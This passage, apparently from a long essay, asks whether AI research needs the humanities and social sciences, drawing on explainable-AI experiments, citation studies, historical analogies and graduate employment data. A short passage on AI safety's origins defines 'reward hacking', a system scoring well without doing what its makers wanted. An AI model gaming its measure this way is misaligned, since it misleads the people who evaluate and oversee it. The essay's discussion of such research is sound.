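COSSA, the social scientists' lobby, goes further and says that AI and machine translation "would not be possible without basic research in linguistics". The history is more mixed. Early translation programs relied on grammatical rules that people wrote by hand. Frederick Jelinek, who reputedly joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, led a group at IBM that had more success in the late 1980s by letting a computer look for patterns in Canadian parliamentary debates, which existed in English and French.

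Today's language models learn what a word means from the words around it, an idea that linguists developed in the 1950s. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an ancestor of modern neural networks in the same decade, was a psychologist. AI owes a good deal to old ideas from these fields, but that doesn't show what AI would lose by ignoring their current work.

### When explanations backfired

Better evidence comes from research on "explainable AI". *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes this research as a warning to the rest of the field. Computer scientists built tools that show why a model gave a particular answer, assuming that people who saw the reasons would work better with the model. Experiments showed that explanations can instead make people rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

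In one such experiment, published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. When the AI also explained its answers, people became more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong, and did no better than with the advice alone.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard borrowed an idea from studies of how doctors avoid errors in diagnosis. In one version of their system, people had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. This reduced reliance on bad advice more than explanations did, although people liked the system less.

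Many AI rules depend on a person checking the machine, including the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. If an explanation makes the checker more trusting, a rule that requires explanations could make a system less safe. Researchers had to study people as well as the model to discover this effect.

But many of the researchers who discovered it were computer scientists, who needed the methods of psychology more than they needed psychologists on the team. A country that stopped funding psychology would keep the existing methods and lose mainly the new ones that psychologists would have developed.

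Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that studies with human subjects provide valuable evidence, but technical researchers valued them less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Many studies of AI's harms use no human subjects. Some researchers instead ask a language model to simulate how people would react, which is much cheaper but may miss the harm they want to measure.

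The survey probably overstates researchers' enthusiasm for studying people, since Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. The main obstacles researchers reported were lack of time, money and access to participants. An experiment with people can take months, so a developer racing to release a model has a reason to skip it. Bo and colleagues did not test whether competition leads developers to skip such experiments.

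### A plan to build AI differently

*Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, makes a bolder case for the humanities and arts. It argues that AI has taken a "qualitative turn". Older systems mostly produced numbers, which engineers could check. Newer ones produce stories, pictures and advice, which often can't be checked against a single right answer. Scholars of literature and art have long worked on this kind of material.

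The group wants these scholars to help design AI systems and the tests for them, instead of criticising them afterwards. One of its examples is software that summarises spoken conversations between doctors and patients. A summary can be medically accurate and still leave out what the illness is like for the patient. Hemment and colleagues think people who study how patients describe illness could help developers preserve such details. They also want AI that can present several reasonable interpretations of a text or situation, each with its context, whereas current systems tend to give one answer in a neutral voice.

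These are sensible things to try, but the white paper is only a plan. Hemment and colleagues call the research "high-risk" because much of what people do when they interpret something is hard to turn into a procedure.

Two of their supporting claims are weak. They credit DeepSeek's success to the humanities scholars in its technical teams, but the company's papers attribute its low costs to engineering, such as using only part of the model for each word. They also wrote in July 2025 that AI's performance was stagnating because developers all used similar designs, but models have improved greatly since then with broadly the same designs. This undermines the argument that AI needs the humanities to keep advancing, though not the argument that a more capable model may still misread a patient or a culture.

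### How much AI research draws on other fields

Academic papers cite the work they build on, so researchers can count citations to see which fields influence AI. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this for papers going back to 1950. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Rahwan, one of the co-authors, adds in a summary titled *evolution of AI* that AI came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

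Social scientists can neglect AI research too. Industry was replacing universities at the centre of the field, and Frank, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, worried that social scientists were less likely to cite papers from companies and so might miss a technology's effects until it was already in use.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, looked at about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They measured how widely the papers cited other fields with an index:

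1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₂₃²)

Each *p* is the share of citations that goes to one of 23 fields. The index is 0 if all citations go to a single field and 0.5 if they divide equally between two. For language research it fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08. (The fall to 0.31 in the paper's abstract matches its figures for how other fields cite language research, not the reverse.)

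The more recent *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) covers about 100,000 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024. The researchers used software to find sentences about social concerns such as fairness, safety, health or misinformation, then identified the writers' fields from their earlier publications.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
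| Language research: citations that go to computer science (Wahle and colleagues) | 54% (1990) | 83% (2020) |
| Language research: linguistics' share of citations outside computer science (Wahle and colleagues) | 60% (2000) | 27% (2020) |
| Social content written by teams of computer scientists and engineers only (Markus and colleagues) | 49% (2014) | 71% (2024) |
| Social content written by teams with a social scientist or humanist and no natural scientist (Markus and colleagues) | 26% (2014) | 4% (2024) |

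Computer scientists therefore still write about society, but increasingly without social scientists or humanists. Teams that include these scholars still devote more of their papers to social questions, about 21% of sentences compared with 8% for computer scientists alone, but they write a shrinking share of the papers.

Markus and colleagues suggest that computer scientists may now care more about these questions, which would be good news. But their method can't distinguish a careful study of discrimination from a passing remark about it. It may also count social scientists who work mainly with computers as computer scientists.

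This trend began before governments were promising to win an AI race. Language researchers were already turning towards computer science in the 1990s, when statistical methods began to outperform hand-written rules.

### Did safety research need these fields?

Wahle and colleagues found that before 2000, the most cited papers in language research tended to draw on a wider range of fields than the rest, but in the 2010s they drew on a narrower range. This gives some support to the view that AI researchers stopped citing other fields because those fields had stopped being useful. However, citations record only the work that researchers noticed. A team that never read the work on over-reliance would not cite it, and would still make the mistake it describes.

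Philosophers have a good claim to have started AI safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to writers such as Nick Bostrom, who asked what would happen if people built a machine far more capable than themselves. Engineers later turned this concern into five problems they could work on in a laboratory. One was "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. Economists already knew a similar problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

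Since then, engineers have developed most of the methods for training and testing models. The sceptic is therefore largely right about the techniques but wrong about the questions. Bostrom's work also cost little compared with training a model, so such work is a poor candidate for cuts, although nobody could have known in advance which philosopher's work would prove useful.

### Learning from history, and being misled by it

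The case for using these fields in government rests on countries' past experience with dangerous technologies. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on getting AI to follow human values, cites a list of what each field could contribute. Political scientists and economists, for example, study commitment, or how one party can trust another to keep a promise. The difficulty of establishing that trust is one of the main obstacles to an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

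Such research has influenced policy before. Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how two countries that both wanted peace could still go to war because each feared that the other would strike first. He was among those who urged Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline. The Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders took hours to arrive, probably did more to persuade the two governments, but Schelling and others had already worked out the idea by the time they wanted it.

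Officials who know a little history can also make serious mistakes. In February 1976 an American soldier died of a new strain of swine flu, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government stopped the campaign in December, after some of them developed a rare illness that causes paralysis.

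Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, discussed the case in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised anyone tempted by a comparison to write down the differences as well as the similarities. In 1976, a list of differences would have included that doctors now had antibiotics, unavailable in 1918, for the pneumonia that often followed flu, and that the virus had not spread beyond one army base.

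The same exercise is useful for the comparison between AI and the space race. Scott points out that the space race mainly affected aerospace and telecommunications, whereas AI is likely to affect the whole economy. Politicians also rarely mention one similarity, which is that the space race led to cooperation. In 1967 the rivals agreed to a treaty that called space the "province of all mankind". Scott shows how the comparison could mislead a government, but does not identify a decision that went wrong because of it.

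Chatham House adds that people who assume AI is a race have little room to ask whether winning it would be good for everyone. Historians and philosophers are trained to ask such questions, but a government can employ many of them and still ignore their advice. Cutting their research also does little immediate harm to that advice, because the existing experts remain. The harm would come years later, when they retire and nobody has trained their successors.

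### Jobs for philosophers

AI companies pay for the humanities to a small extent, as one would expect if they needed them. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reported in July that a growing number of AI labs were hiring philosophers. Some companies approach philosophy students before they graduate, according to *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist.

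Socrates thought that wisdom begins with knowing how little one knows, and developers have tried to build this kind of humility into their models. The summary also reports that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, credits these efforts with a fall across the industry in "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Gabriel is well placed to know, but also has a stake in philosophy being seen as valuable. Better training and web search would also reduce false statements.

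Bilanz's *Geisteswissenschaften werden nicht zur Jobmaschine* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, studied English at university and says that studying the humanities is "more important than ever". Tim von Felten, who wrote the Swiss commentary, is unconvinced. He guesses that the AI industry can employ perhaps a hundred philosophers, and that fewer than a thousand people will ever make a living from the philosophy of AI. Even a thousand jobs would employ only about 0.6% of the Americans who earned humanities degrees in 2025.

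A larger effect is possible if AI takes over technical work and makes judgement and clear writing more valuable in ordinary jobs. The New York Fed's *Outcomes by Major* (2026) gives some evidence on recent American graduates, aged 22 to 27. The figures below, quoted by Techstrong IT, are for 2024.

| Subject | Unemployed | In a job that doesn't usually need a degree | Median full-time pay |
|---|---|---|---|
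| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 |
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 |
| All subjects | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 |

Philosophers find work more easily than programmers by the measure in the first column, but the other columns show that nearly half of the philosophers had jobs that didn't require a degree, and that the computer scientists earned two-thirds more. Anthropology, a social science, had the highest unemployment of any subject, at 7.9%, according to *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026).

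Small differences between subjects may also be due to chance, since a survey reaches few recent philosophy graduates. EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* criticised how people had used an earlier edition of the unemployment figures.

These figures predate the hiring that made news in 2026. For early 2026, the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* gives rates for all recent graduates together. About 5.7% were unemployed, and 41.5% were in jobs that don't usually need a degree. So far there is no good evidence that AI has raised demand for humanities graduates as a group.

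Company jobs are also an imperfect substitute for university research. A philosopher at an AI lab can influence a model that hundreds of millions of people use, which few professors can do. But a lab has little reason to pay for research that might show it should not build its product, and no reason to pay for research unrelated to its business, such as a history of medieval trade.

### The case that doesn't depend on AI

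The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum defended the humanities and arts in *Not for Profit* (2010), years before governments began to talk of an AI race. She argued that countries were cutting these subjects in pursuit of economic growth, and would end up with "generations of useful machines, rather than complete citizens". In her view, citizens of a democracy need to be able to question arguments and authority, see the world's problems from beyond their own country, and imagine what it is like to be someone very different. Philosophy, history and literature give them practice in doing this. A student who reads a novel about a poor migrant, for example, spends several hours seeing the world as the migrant does.

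Nussbaum relies more on philosophy and examples of good teaching than on measurements of what students learn. She thinks a humanities education is necessary for a healthy democracy but doesn't claim it is enough. The collapse of German democracy in 1933 therefore doesn't refute her, even though Germany had some of the world's best humanities departments at the time.

Nussbaum's argument is still about usefulness, though to democracy rather than the economy. The literary scholar Stanley Fish went further in 2008, writing that the humanities are of no use at all and that this is to their credit. On this view, defending history because it helps AI concedes too much. A funder who accepts that defense will pay for the historian of arms control but not the historian of medieval trade, and will drop both if their work turns out to be unnecessary for AI. SBE's experience supports this fear, since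 NSF advertised the directorate's usefulness against foreign rivals and still proposed to cut it.

Hemment and colleagues want the humanities to help build AI, but they also want to protect inquiry that "resists instrumentalisation", meaning work that nobody should have to justify by its uses. Fish defends the humanities while calling them useless, but a politician with a budget to cut may agree that they are useless and conclude that they should lose their funding.

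Still, an argument that did not rest on usefulness has worked before, during an earlier technology race. In 1969 a senator asked the physicist Robert Wilson whether a new particle accelerator would help the United States compete with the Soviet Union. Wilson put it in the same class as good painting, sculpture and poetry, and said that it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to help make it worth defending". Congress paid for the accelerator. It may have helped that physicists, unlike poets, already had a reputation for usefulness because they had built the atomic bomb.
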